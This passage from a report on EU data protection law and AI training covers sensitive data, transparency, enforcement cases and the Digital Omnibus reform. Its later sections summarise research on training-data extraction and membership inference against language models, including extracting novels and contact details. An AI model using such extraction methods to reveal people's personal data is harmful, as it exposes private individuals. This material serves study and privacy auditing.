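Search engine operators have the same problem, since they also copy pages without knowing what is on them. The Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with this in *GC and Others* in 2019. Four people had asked Google to remove links from the results for their names. One link led to a satirical montage about an affair with a mayor, and others to reports of a conviction for sexually assaulting children. Google refused, the French regulator closed their complaints, and France's highest administrative court asked the CJEU whether the prohibition on processing sensitive data applied to search engines.

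The CJEU held that the prohibition applies to search engines, with no general exemption, but only to what a search engine itself does. Google was responsible for displaying the link to people who searched for a name, not for the information being on somebody else's page. The prohibition therefore applied only "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice meant when a person asked Google to remove a link. Google then had to check whether keeping the link was strictly necessary for other people's freedom of information.

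The EDPB thinks this reasoning can sometimes cover a developer that picks up sensitive data by accident. It sets four conditions:

- The processing has relevant similarities to that of a search engine.
- The company collects the sensitive data only incidentally, despite measures to prevent it.
- The company would find it difficult or impossible to tell whether, and how much, such data is included.
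- The company takes measures within its powers to stop the data from spreading.

Those measures apply from data collection through deployment. Before scraping, the company must set precise criteria for what to collect and filter out sensitive sources. After scraping, it must delete sensitive data as soon as it identifies any, including when someone makes a plausible request. During development, it must test whether outsiders can extract such data from the model and add filters to the system's output. Once the chatbot is running, the company must keep monitoring its output and block any sensitive data those filters miss.

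Under these conditions, it matters a great deal where the woman wrote her post. If she mentioned her seizures on a cycling forum, a careful company might well have collected the remark by accident. But anyone can tell from an epilepsy forum's name that it is full of health data, so a company that scrapes it can hardly call the collection incidental.

The comparison with search engines has weak points. Google can remove a link from the results for a name, but a trained model has no equivalent list of links for a developer to edit, and output filters can fail. The CJEU also relaxed the rule for a service that sends readers to a source, whereas a chatbot may give the information without one. The EDPB doesn't say which similarities are relevant, although it insists that the judgment isn't a general exemption.

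Its third condition also has the awkward side effect that the less a company knows about its own data, the more easily it can say it could not tell what the data contained. The requirement to set precise criteria beforehand limits this, but regulators would have to enforce that requirement strictly.

Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) credits the EDPB with admitting that controllers may not know what they have collected and can't easily make a model unlearn it, but objects that the requirements don't always take account of these limits. Moerel's objection to the European Commission's proposed exemption for "residual" sensitive data also applies here. A useful chatbot should know that the Pope is a Catholic and that King Charles has had cancer, so developers leave such facts in on purpose, and a rule about accidental collection can't cover them. The GDPR makes an exception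 for sensitive data that people have manifestly made public themselves, as some public figures have, but developers would have to rely on it case by case.

### Telling people

When a controller gets someone's personal data from another source, Article 14 requires it to tell that person who it is, what it is doing with the data and why, where the data came from and what rights they have. A company that scrapes millions of pages can't write to everyone on them. The GDPR makes an exception where informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but the EDPB warns that controllers outside archiving, research and statistics shouldn't rely on it routinely. The company has to weigh the effort of informing people against how not knowing would affect them, considering the dataset as a whole, including how many people are in it, how old the data is and what safeguards protect them.

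Whether a developer must notify people individually depends on the effort involved. In one of the EDPB's examples, a developer collects posts from social media and discussion forums going back 20 years, without direct identifiers, and doesn't have to contact each person who wrote them. In another, a provider fine-tunes a model on two years of discussion in a closed group of 5,000 people, with their full names and email addresses, and has to notify each of them. This test has the odd result that a company that scrapes the whole web owes people less individual notice than one that scrapes a single group, but it also means that the company doesn't have to identify anonymous writers just to notify them.

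Even when the exception applies, the company must publish the information. It should name its sources as precisely as it can, describe its crawler, and say which types of source it has left out and why. The EDPB also recommends a searchable list of web addresses with the dates of collection. Such lists would be a big improvement for the woman, who could search each developer's for the forum.

### What minimisation demands

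Data minimisation limits personal data to what is adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose. It doesn't set a maximum size for a dataset. The EDPB states that developers may train on large volumes of data, provided that they process only the personal data they need.

Most of the compliance work comes before scraping starts. The company should consider synthetic data, write precise collection criteria and list the data it expects to find. It should filter out categories it doesn't need, such as bank transactions and location data, and exclude whole types of website that inherently contain sensitive material. It should also avoid sites that object to scraping. Under the draft, ignoring robots.txt weakens a company's legal position on both data minimisation and people's expectations.

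During and after collection, the developer should run filters that recognise personal data, such as social security numbers, by its format. Where feasible, the developer should also anonymise or pseudonymise real data, or replace it with synthetic data.

The Ghent company's plan to follow links and keep whatever is well written fails most of these requirements. It has no criteria about people. Korff cites the Court's statement that a controller may not collect personal data in a "generalised and indiscriminate manner", which describes untargeted scraping rather well. The company could repair the plan by starting from chosen sources, excluding health forums and removing identifiers early, and it would still have a very large dataset.

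### Whether current training is lawful

Many regulators and lawyers think that the GDPR already permits training on scraped data if the developer takes enough care. Moerel reports that the EDPB, the French regulator and the supervisor of the EU's own institutions have all accepted that legitimate interest could be a legal basis for it, with suitable safeguards. The practical case for this view is strong, because without a reading like this nobody could lawfully train on the open web in the EU, and a strict approach to Article 9 would have made ordinary search engines unlawful too.

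Korff draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same articles. Since a large scrape always contains sensitive data, Article 9 applies to it. Korff argues that a controller can then rely on legitimate interest in only three situations: when certain political, religious and similar bodies process data on their own members and contacts, when people have manifestly made the data public, and when the processing is for legal claims. Only the exception for public data could help a scraper, and the Court reads it narrowly. In 2024, the Court also ruled that Meta could not combine all the data it held on people for targeted advertising without limits of time or type. Korff extends this ruling to AI training and considers bulk scraping without such limits incompatible with the GDPR.

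The advertising ruling is the weaker part of this argument. It concerned profiles that Meta built to target the people described, while a developer training a language model usually has no interest in any particular person. The Article 9 argument is much harder to answer. Korff made it before the EDPB proposed its search engine analogy, and developers more or less have to rely on that analogy to avoid his conclusion. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) summarises a later paper in which Korff also criticises the EU's AI Act, a separate law, for weakening the rules on purpose and sensitive data where people need them most.

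The Austrian privacy group noyb, which Schrems founded, has also opposed Meta's plan to train AI on its users' data. It argues that Meta should have asked users to opt in instead of claiming a legitimate interest. In IBTimes UK's *NOYB Threatens Meta With Lawsuit if it Collects Personal Data of Europeans*, Schrems calls Meta's approach "neither legal nor necessary" and asks how Meta could have a legitimate interest in training AI on users' data when it has none in targeting them with ads.

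noyb's argument about consent is better suited to Meta than to the company in Ghent. Meta can put a question on its users' screens, so it can't plead that asking is impossible. A scraper truly can't ask, and whether that is a reason to excuse it or a reason to forbid the scraping is a large part of what the two sides disagree about. The American privacy group EPIC responded to the EDPB's consultation by urging it to "go further".

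The EDPB's guidelines will not bind the courts even when they are final. If judges accept the comparison with search engines, the lawfulness of a model will depend largely on what its developer can prove it filtered out. If they reject it, developers will have no obvious legal ground for processing the sensitive data that every large scrape picks up, unless the law changes.

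## Enforcement so far and the proposal to change the GDPR

The best-known European cases about AI training have left most of the legal questions open. An Italian court cancelled a fine against OpenAI without deciding whether the company had broken the law. A German court let Meta go ahead with training after only a quick, preliminary review. EU governments have been arguing over whether to amend the GDPR to address these questions.

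### Italy's fine against OpenAI

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month. OpenAI restored the service after it published more information about training, added an age check and gave Europeans a form to object to the use of their data.

After further investigation, the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI in December 2024. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and had not told people enough about it. It also criticised OpenAI for failing to report a data breach and for weak age checks. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate because it was nearly twenty times the company's revenue in Italy during the relevant period.

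On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the fine on jurisdictional grounds. It did not rule on the alleged breaches, so the judgment is not evidence of whether the training was lawful.

### The one-stop shop

The jurisdiction problem comes from a GDPR rule called the one-stop shop. When a company processes data across several EU countries, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment takes the lead. It investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they object and the authorities can't agree, the EDPB decides. Other authorities can still take urgent measures on their own territory, normally for up to three months.

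A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so every national regulator can act against it. OpenAI was in this position in 2023. In February 2024 its new Irish subsidiary took over responsibility for European users' data, which made Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) the lead authority. The EDPB had said in 2019 that a case can pass to a new lead authority at any time before the final decision. The Garante sent its file to Dublin but continued to handle the breaches it considered finished. Ten months after the subsidiary took over, the Garante announced the fine for those breaches.

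The rule spares companies from contradictory orders and gives people one decision that applies across the EU. But it also lets a company change its regulator during an investigation by moving responsibility to a new office. Companies with no EU establishment can face faster action. In January 2025 the Garante questioned one such company, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and within days ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

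### Meta in Dublin and Cologne

Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin, so the DPC was clearly in charge when Meta decided to train AI on Europeans' public posts. Meta paused the plan in June 2024 at the DPC's request. The DPC also asked for the EDPB's December 2024 opinion on AI models. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would start training on 27 May, using adults' public posts and comments and their conversations with its chatbot.

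The DPC did not stop the training. In a statement that May, it listed improvements Meta had made, including clearer notices, a simpler objection form and better removal of identifying details. It also told Meta to report in October on how well the safeguards worked. This is some reassurance, but the DPC's decision not to intervene is not a ruling that the training is lawful.

A German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an interim injunction against Meta. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to begin. It thought that Meta had a legitimate interest, that no milder method would work as well, and that users' interests did not outweigh Meta's. It counted in Meta's favour that search engines could already find the posts, that Meta removed direct identifiers such as names and email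 addresses, and that users could object or make their posts private. For sensitive data about third parties, the court drew on the same search engine case that the EDPB used a year later.

The Cologne ruling came in summary proceedings, in which a court decides quickly on a provisional view of the law. The case also concerned a company's own users, who had received a notice and could fill in a form. The woman on the epilepsy forum would have neither, so the ruling gives scrapers little support. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein rejected a similar application from SOMI, a Dutch foundation, because the matter was not urgent enough, so it too left the main question undecided.

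The DPC has been tougher on X. In August 2024 it took X to the Irish High Court for using public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected from Europeans between May and August, and in April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry.

### How the AI article disappeared and came back

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Its Article 88c would have named developing and operating AI as a potential legitimate interest. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, companies would still have had to pass the necessity and balancing tests and give people an "unconditional right to object". The Commission also wanted a narrower definition of personal data and a new exception for sensitive data in AI systems.

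The proposal then went to the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. Cyprus chaired the Council in the first half of 2026, and its drafts removed much of the package. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal of the new definition. A second draft, dated 15 April, also removed Article 88c. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* presented the Council's position as final, but that position lasted about five months.

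The draft moved what was left of the AI article into a recital, one of the explanatory passages that accompany EU laws. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) notes that recitals can influence how courts interpret a law but are not binding as its articles are. Several governments thought the draft did not go far enough. Tar (2026) reported in *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support* that the file came off the agenda of the ambassadors' 26 June meeting because too few states backed it. Germany led a group that asked for more time and included Italy, Poland, Sweden and Denmark, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by AAVIT, a Czech trade association.

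Ireland took over the chair in July. In September noyb published a leaked Irish draft in which the AI article had returned, renumbered 88bis (noyb, *KI*, 2026). After further changes, including a reference to the right to object, the Council agreed its position on 21 October.

*Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026) attributes the reversal largely to lobbying. One piece of evidence is an email from March 2026 in which Meta's chief lobbyist for the Nordic countries asked a Danish official to discuss reports that the Council was undoing some of the Commission's proposals. The email shows that Meta was worried and had an official it could approach, but not that it changed anyone's mind. Some governments also needed little persuading. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) names Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark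 as states that had pushed for further changes throughout.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament plans to agree its position in February 2027, and only then can it negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission. The process may be slow, as Ströbele Romero reports that members proposed more than 1,500 amendments to the first draft and that the two members in charge disagree about the basic aim. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rules out compromises on data protection, while the conservative Aura Salla wants "a real deregulation agenda". Their committees' joint draft of June leaned towards Kaljurand on at least one point, since it largely kept the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

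### How Germany voted

Reports conflict on whether Germany supported the Council's position. noyb's *AI* (2026) reports that the Council approved it "with the support of Germany". Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that Germany voted against it, along with Austria and Estonia. The Council publishes each state's vote when it adopts a law, but this was a negotiating position, and there seems to be no public tally.

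Rudl's account of the vote is more likely to be right, because it names the three states and gives some of Germany's reasons. Germany wanted the Commission to assess the effects of the proposed cookie rules beforehand. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that Germany also thought the text protected trade secrets too weakly. noyb is probably right about Germany's attitude to the AI article itself. In September it described German proposals that went further than the Irish draft and would have cut back people's rights to information and correction. Ströbele Romero reports that Germany also held up a vote around the end of that month so that it could propose exempting some companies, charities and individuals from the GDPR altogether.

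Germany therefore seems to have favoured the AI article but voted against the package that contained it. Austria's government rejected the compromise as not ambitious enough in a press release, *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (APA-OTS, 2026), so its opposition wasn't mainly about privacy either. Of the three, only Estonia is on record as objecting to the AI article. Like Bulgaria and Latvia, it argued that the GDPR should not contain special rules for one technology.

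### What the Council's text would do

The table sets the present law beside the two proposals. The Council column follows Cornelißen's account.

| Issue | GDPR now | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for AI | Possible, case by case | Named in Article 88c | Named in Article 88bis |
| Right to object | The person gives grounds, and the company can sometimes override them | Unconditional | The existing right, whatever legal basis the company uses |
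| Sensitive data in training sets | Prohibited, with narrow exceptions | New exception if removal isn't feasible | New exception for incidental leftovers |
| Pseudonymised data | Personal if the holder can identify people | Narrower definition of personal data | Same definition, plus a new Article 25a |

The Council's version gives people a weaker right to object than the Commission's did. The woman with epilepsy could simply have refused under the Commission's proposal, but the Council's would leave her only the qualified right she has now. noyb dismisses the new reference to the right to object because that right would apply anyway. This is true for companies that rely on legitimate interest. But the present right doesn't cover companies that rely on, for example, a contract with their users, so extending it to all AI processing would be a small gain.

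The exception for sensitive data may matter more than Article 88bis, because Article 9 is the harder obstacle for anyone who scrapes the web. Developers currently have to hope that courts will accept the EDPB's comparison with search engines. The Council would give them an exception in law, provided that the sensitive data is an incidental remainder they did not collect on purpose. A company that finds such data would have to delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. Like the EDPB's comparison, the exception would cover a stray remark on a cycling forum more easily than a scraped epilepsy forum.

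Article 25a concerns data without direct identifiers. Suppose the forum's owner replaces every username with a code, keeps the key and sells the posts to a developer. If the developer can't identify the members, the posts would not count as personal data for the developer, and the GDPR would not apply to what it did with them. If it passed them to someone who could identify the members, they would become personal data again. The GDPR would always apply to a contractor that processes data on somebody else's behalf.

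The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in September 2025, in a case about comments that a banking authority had passed to a consultancy, so Article 25a partly restates existing case law. It is hard to apply to ordinary writing, because anyone who pasted a sentence from the woman's post into a search engine might find the original thread and her username. A developer that buys "pseudonymised" posts would need to check for this, and much will depend on the guidance that the Council wants the EDPB to issue.

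### Whether Article 88bis changes the balancing test

According to noyb, Article 88bis would make any processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, with companies' interests generally prevailing over people's rights. Cornelißen reads it more narrowly, arguing that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, because Article 88bis lets them rely on Article 6(1)(f), which requires that weighing.

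Cornelißen's view fits the wording better. Article 88bis would confirm that a company can have a legitimate interest in developing and running AI, which the EDPB already accepts. Companies would still have to show that the processing is necessary and weigh its effects on people. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a legal commentary from June, made the same point about the Commission's version and concluded that it would bring companies limited practical benefit.

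The GDPR already contains a similar sentence about advertising, in a recital that says direct marketing may count as a legitimate interest. Meta could point to this recital in the 2023 case about its data practices, but it did not settle the balance between Meta's interests and those of its users. The Court of Justice held that users could not reasonably expect Meta to personalise ads with their data without consent, and that their interests prevailed.

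That was only a recital, though, whereas Article 88bis would be binding. Judges tend to assume that lawmakers add an article to change something. A company could argue that the EU had already weighed AI against privacy in general, so a regulator would have to show what was unusual about the company's case. In a close case such as the epilepsy forum, noyb's prediction could then come true even though noyb misreads the text. Parliament could prevent this by adding a sentence stating that Article 88bis creates no presumption in the company's favour.

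The article also covers running AI systems, so a company might cite it to defend a chatbot that uses years of stored messages to personalise its answers or ads. People would still have the right to stop, without giving a reason, the use of their data for direct marketing.

### Legal certainty and the cost of the GDPR

Supporters of reform want a rule that companies can rely on before they spend money on training. In IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), industry associations argue for such a rule because a recital alone would let each country interpret the law differently, which would especially hurt small firms and startups in central and eastern Europe. Salla adds that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data.

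The court cases support part of this argument. More than three years after the Garante first acted against ChatGPT, there is still no final ruling on whether OpenAI's training was lawful. But the Rome court based its judgment on which authority was in charge, and Article 88bis would not change that. Truth on the Market, which favours reform, warned in March that new wording would achieve little without changes to enforcement.

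Economists have measured some of what the GDPR costs firms. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They estimate that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the arrival of new ones fell by half. In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) compared companies around the world by how much they sold to Europeans. They found that exposure to the GDPR cut profits by about 8 per cent and sales by about 2 per cent. Small technology firms suffered most, while the largest showed no significant loss. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer and colleagues (2024) used records from a cloud computing provider to estimate that the GDPR raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20 per cent on average.

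These are serious costs, and they seem to fall hardest on the firms politicians most want to help. The studies provide much less evidence about the AI article. They cover mainly the years just after 2018, when companies were rewriting consent forms and contracts, and none of them measures the cost of uncertainty about AI training. They also don't put a value on the privacy people gained, and some of the lost apps may have made their money from data they should never have had. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) mentions a saving of €5 billion by 2029, but that is a forecast for the whole package, including cookie banners.

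noyb argues that the reform would help the wrong companies. Most European firms have neither the data nor the capital to compete with Google or Meta, so permission to train on existing data is worth most to whoever already holds the most. This is a good objection to the claim about competitiveness. It is weaker against startups that train on the open web, where they can collect much the same text as their larger rivals, if they can afford the lawyers.

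The EU's data protection authorities firmly opposed the new definition of personal data in joint opinion 2/2026, issued in February 2026 by the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the definition would "significantly narrow the concept", according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Accounts of their view on the AI article differ. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of slides from the IAPP, they saw no need to add legitimate interest as a basis, while Agence Europe (2026) reported that they were in favour if the law included safeguards. Both can be true, because the authorities could accept legitimate interest as a basis for AI training and still think the GDPR allows it without a new article.

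### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so developers there usually don't need a legal basis to train on personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which in privacy cases often means holding companies to what they told their customers. In February 2024 it warned that a company could break the law by quietly rewriting its privacy policy to allow AI training on data it already held. This approach protects a chatbot's users better than it protects the woman on the forum, because the company that scraped her post never promised her anything.

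State laws fill some of the gaps. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect their biometric data, such as facial measurements, without consent. People sued Clearview AI under this and other laws after it scraped billions of photographs from the web to build a face recognition service for the police. Clearview could not afford large damages, so in March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gives the people in the photographs a 23 per cent stake in the company. The stake was worth about $52 million at the time, and they stand to gain if Clearview's business grows.

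## What models memorise, and whether a model is itself personal data

The GDPR gives people rights over their personal data, but a trained model may not contain any. Whether the woman with epilepsy could object to a model already trained on her post depends partly on what is left of the post in its weights, which researchers can test, and partly on what the law counts as holding someone's data.

### Why models store some of their training text

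A model has memorised a training example if its weights encode the example closely enough for someone to recover it. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce that text, word for word or nearly so.

Models memorise text through the same process by which they learn grammar. Suppose a web page ends with a plumber's ten-digit phone number. General patterns help the model predict the words before the number but are little help with the digits, so a model that has learned only those patterns gives each correct digit a probability of about 10 per cent. Its loss is then 2.3 per digit, or 23 for the whole number. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, and this loss can fall much further only if the weights encode the number itself.

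A single page changes a model's weights very little, and later batches of text may undo the change. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) reviews earlier research which found that memorisation rises with repetition, model size and the amount of context in the prompt. A phone number that appears on 500 pages pushes the weights the same way 500 times. A bigger model can store more detail. A long prompt copied from the original page points to one particular continuation, while "call me on" could be followed by millions of different numbers.

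Subramani and colleagues tested whether larger models reproduce more personal data, using 483 genuine email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers from the Pile. They gave models trained on the Pile up to 80 tokens of the text before each one. The smallest model, with 160 million weights, reproduced 2.7 per cent of them exactly, and the largest, with 6.9 billion, reproduced 13.6 per cent. For email addresses alone, the rate rose from 2.3 to 19.6 per cent. The rate for phone numbers stayed below 5 per cent at every model size.

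Repetition is an imperfect guide to what a model memorises. Al Sahili and colleagues tested 1,000 passages that each appear only once in the Pile, and a model with 1.3 billion weights completed about half of them perfectly. A single appearance can clearly be enough, though the rate for ordinary text would probably be much lower, because these passages came from a contest in extracting training data. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that in a small fine-tuned model, the number of times a personal detail appeared was a poor predictor of whether it could be extracted.

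### How researchers measure it

The standard test for memorisation gives a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data. The passage counts as memorised only if the model reproduces the remaining 50 tokens exactly. Fifty tokens is about 38 words, far too many to match by luck. Google's VaultGemma, a model trained with differential privacy, showed no detectable memorisation on a test of this kind.

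The test usually makes the model choose the most probable token at every step, so it gets one try. Chatbots normally draw their tokens at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and many people can ask the same question. A probabilistic version of the test therefore works out how likely the model is to produce the exact text, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If a phone number takes up four tokens and the model gives each correct one a probability of 32 per cent, the chance of getting the whole number is 0.32^4, or about 1 per cent. Over n independent tries with a chance p each time:

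chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the model has a 1 per cent chance of producing the number on each try, the chance that it does so at least once is about 63 per cent in 100 tries (1 − 0.99^100) and about 95 per cent in 300. The standard test could miss this number, because a wrong digit might be slightly more probable than the right one at some point.

Someone who tries 100 times to extract a phone number from a model may also get 100 different numbers, with no way of telling which is real. Al Sahili and colleagues compared methods for picking the genuine text from a set of candidates, and found that most did about as well as choosing the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability.

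### Membership inference

Those methods come from membership inference, which tries to tell whether a particular text was in the training data, without necessarily recovering it. It relies on models assigning slightly higher probabilities to text they were trained on.

On large models the difference is usually too small to be useful. Models often train on most of their data only once or a few times. Some texts are also easy to predict even if the model never trained on them, so a high score may only mean that a sentence is a cliché. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight methods on about 24,500 passages containing email addresses, in 25 languages. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random training passage above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The methods scored between 0.50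 and 0.60, averaging 0.525 for English.

Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *The Model's Language Matters*, fine-tuned small models on medical sentences, going through them 30 times, which ought to make it easier to detect whether a sentence was in the training data. Their attack was right 59 per cent of the time in English and 50 per cent in French. Some of the better results in earlier research were illusory. Al Sahili and colleagues describe a study in which a program that only counted words could separate "seen" from "unseen" texts almost perfectly without using the model, because the two sets came from different periods.

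This weakness helps protect people's privacy, because a stranger who could show that the woman's writing was in a dataset of epilepsy posts would reveal her condition. But it also makes it hard for her to prove that a developer used her post, since developers rarely publish their training data and no court should rely on a test that barely beats chance. Extracting a long, distinctive passage from the model is much better evidence, though failing to extract one proves very little because the model may have trained on the post without memorising it.

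### What experiments with books show

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract thirteen novels, eleven of them still in copyright in the United States, from four commercial models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They ran the tests in August and September 2025 and measured how much of each book the models reproduced in nearly exact passages of at least 100 words.

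Claude produced 95.8 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Gemini 76.8 per cent, Grok 70.3 per cent and GPT-4.1 4.0 per cent. Claude also produced nearly all of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most of the other attempts yielded 10 per cent or less. As a check, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published after the models' training ended, and none of the four could continue even its opening. They warn against ranking the models by these results, because they used different settings for each.

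The experiment proves that a commercial model's weights can hold a very long text and that its safeguards may not prevent the text's extraction. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that another model was already known to have memorised. Famous novels also appear online in many copies and quotations, whereas the woman wrote her post once. Four per cent of a novel is of little use to a reader, but a much shorter extract can expose personal data, because a name and a diagnosis fit in one sentence.

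### How often models reveal personal details

In October 2026, Nazare, Profico and colleagues published one of the larger tests on personal data, *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*. They took web pages from the Pile containing 9,005 Twitter handles, 4,695 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers, and gave seven open models the 200 tokens before each item. GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, did worst for privacy, completing 1,020 of the handles, 726 of the addresses and 495 of the phone numbers, or between 11 and 17 per cent of each type. The smallest Llama model completed between 3 and 6 per cent.

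Nazare and colleagues then translated the prompts into French, Italian, Spanish and German. The larger Llama model still gave 501 handles from Italian prompts, compared with 548 from English ones. A developer that checks for leaks only in English could therefore miss leaks in other languages.

In these tests, the person asking already has the text around the missing detail. They could often just read the rest of the page, unless it has since disappeared or its owner has removed the phone number. When Nazare and colleagues reworded the English prompts, the number of leaked handles and email addresses fell to between a quarter and a third of what it had been.

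Luo and colleagues make the more basic objection that many apparent leaks are guesses. If a prompt mentions Maria Rossi, a model can produce "maria.rossi@gmail.com" even if the address was not in its training data. The researchers tested models with up to 13 billion weights in 32 languages, and measured how much of each answer the prompt already revealed. The largest model correctly completed 1.08 per cent of email addresses and 0.23 per cent of phone numbers. In the successful cases, the prompt typically contained most of the answer, for example in a fax number that differed from the phone number by one digit. There were almost no successes when the prompt revealed less than half of the answer.

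This is a good reason to distrust headline leak rates, including those of Subramani and colleagues, who did not control for such hints. But the hints probably don't explain every leak. If GPT-J were only guessing addresses from names, rewording the prompt should have made less difference than it did. The models that Luo and colleagues tested were also trained on 61 or more languages and different data, so they may have memorised less. And a correct guess still gives a stranger someone's email address, even though no filter on the training data could have prevented it.

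The most relevant evidence for ordinary people comes from *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026), which presents a tool that lets people check what a model associates with their name. In two studies, 303 EU residents used it to test GPT-4o on traits they chose from a list of 50. A companion paper, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026), reports that the model was right at least 60 per cent of the time for 11 traits, including gender (94.4 per cent), sexual orientation (82.9 per cent) and eye colour (74.3 per cent). Average accuracy across all the traits was 45 per cent.

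The model probably inferred or guessed most of this rather than remembering it. A first name usually reveals gender, and a model that calls everybody heterosexual will be right about most people. Participants who thought their name gave away their background got accurate answers 50.3 per cent of the time, compared with 28.4 per cent for the others. Staufer and colleagues point out that the model did well even on less common traits such as blue eyes. But their tool prompts the model with the first two letters of the true answer, mixed in with 20 random pairs of letters. "Bl" easily leads to "blue", while few random pairs begin an eye colour, so the method may have made the model look more accurate than it is.

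Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from a correct answer alone whether a model memorised a record, inferred the fact from clues or guessed the most common value. Full dates of birth are an exception, since the chance of guessing one is below 1 in 35,000, and the models they tested could give them for famous people. The study provides little evidence about the details people fear most, because fewer than 3 per cent of participants were willing to test their phone number or a medical condition.

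Fine-tuning on a small set of private documents may be riskier than pre-training on the web. Using five-word prompts, Mishra and colleagues recovered more than 8,000 different passages from their Italian medical model and fewer than 1,000 from their English one. They attribute the difference to language, but they also used a different base model for each, so the cause is uncertain. Whatever the cause, a hospital that trains a model on patients' notes should test that model rather than rely on reassuring results from another.

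### Hamburg's case that models hold no personal data

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that a language model contains no personal data. It concluded that merely storing a model is therefore not processing under the GDPR, and that people can't demand access to the model or changes to it. They can still exercise their rights over what users type in and what the chatbot answers. Denmark's regulator had taken a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

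Hamburg's main argument is that the tokens a model works with don't identify anyone. A model breaks the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its weights record only how such fragments tend to follow one another. The EU's Court of Justice has found information such as IP addresses and exam answers to be personal data, but in those cases the information pointed to a particular person, which a fragment like "ller" does not.

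This argument doesn't show that a model holds no personal data, because an ordinary text file also consists of small units that mean nothing alone, and it can still contain a name. The answer depends on whether the model retains the order of the units well enough to reproduce a name along with a fact about that person, and the extraction studies show that models sometimes do. Hamburg also argues, correctly, that no key can restore the whole training set, but the woman would be worried about only one post.

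Hamburg's second argument, about effort, is better. Under the Court's case law, a person is identifiable only if the means of identifying them are lawful and don't take disproportionate time, money and labour. Hamburg considers that extraction usually takes an expert attack, may be illegal in Germany, and can't be confirmed without the original training data. Luo and colleagues' findings support this for an obscure person's details. The argument is now much less convincing for well-known text, since Ahmed and colleagues extracted three quarters of a *Harry Potter* novel from Gemini for $2.44, without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safeguards).

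Other regulators and scholars disagree with Hamburg. Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), said when it opened a consultation that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that some models do store personal data, and notes that memorising facts is useful rather than a defect. Memorisation lets a chatbot say when a prime minister was born, for example.

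### The EDPB's test

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) accepted in Opinion 28/2024 that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights in mathematical form. It concluded that regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model built to provide data about people in its training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can never be considered anonymous.

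Any other model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are both insignificant:

- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods
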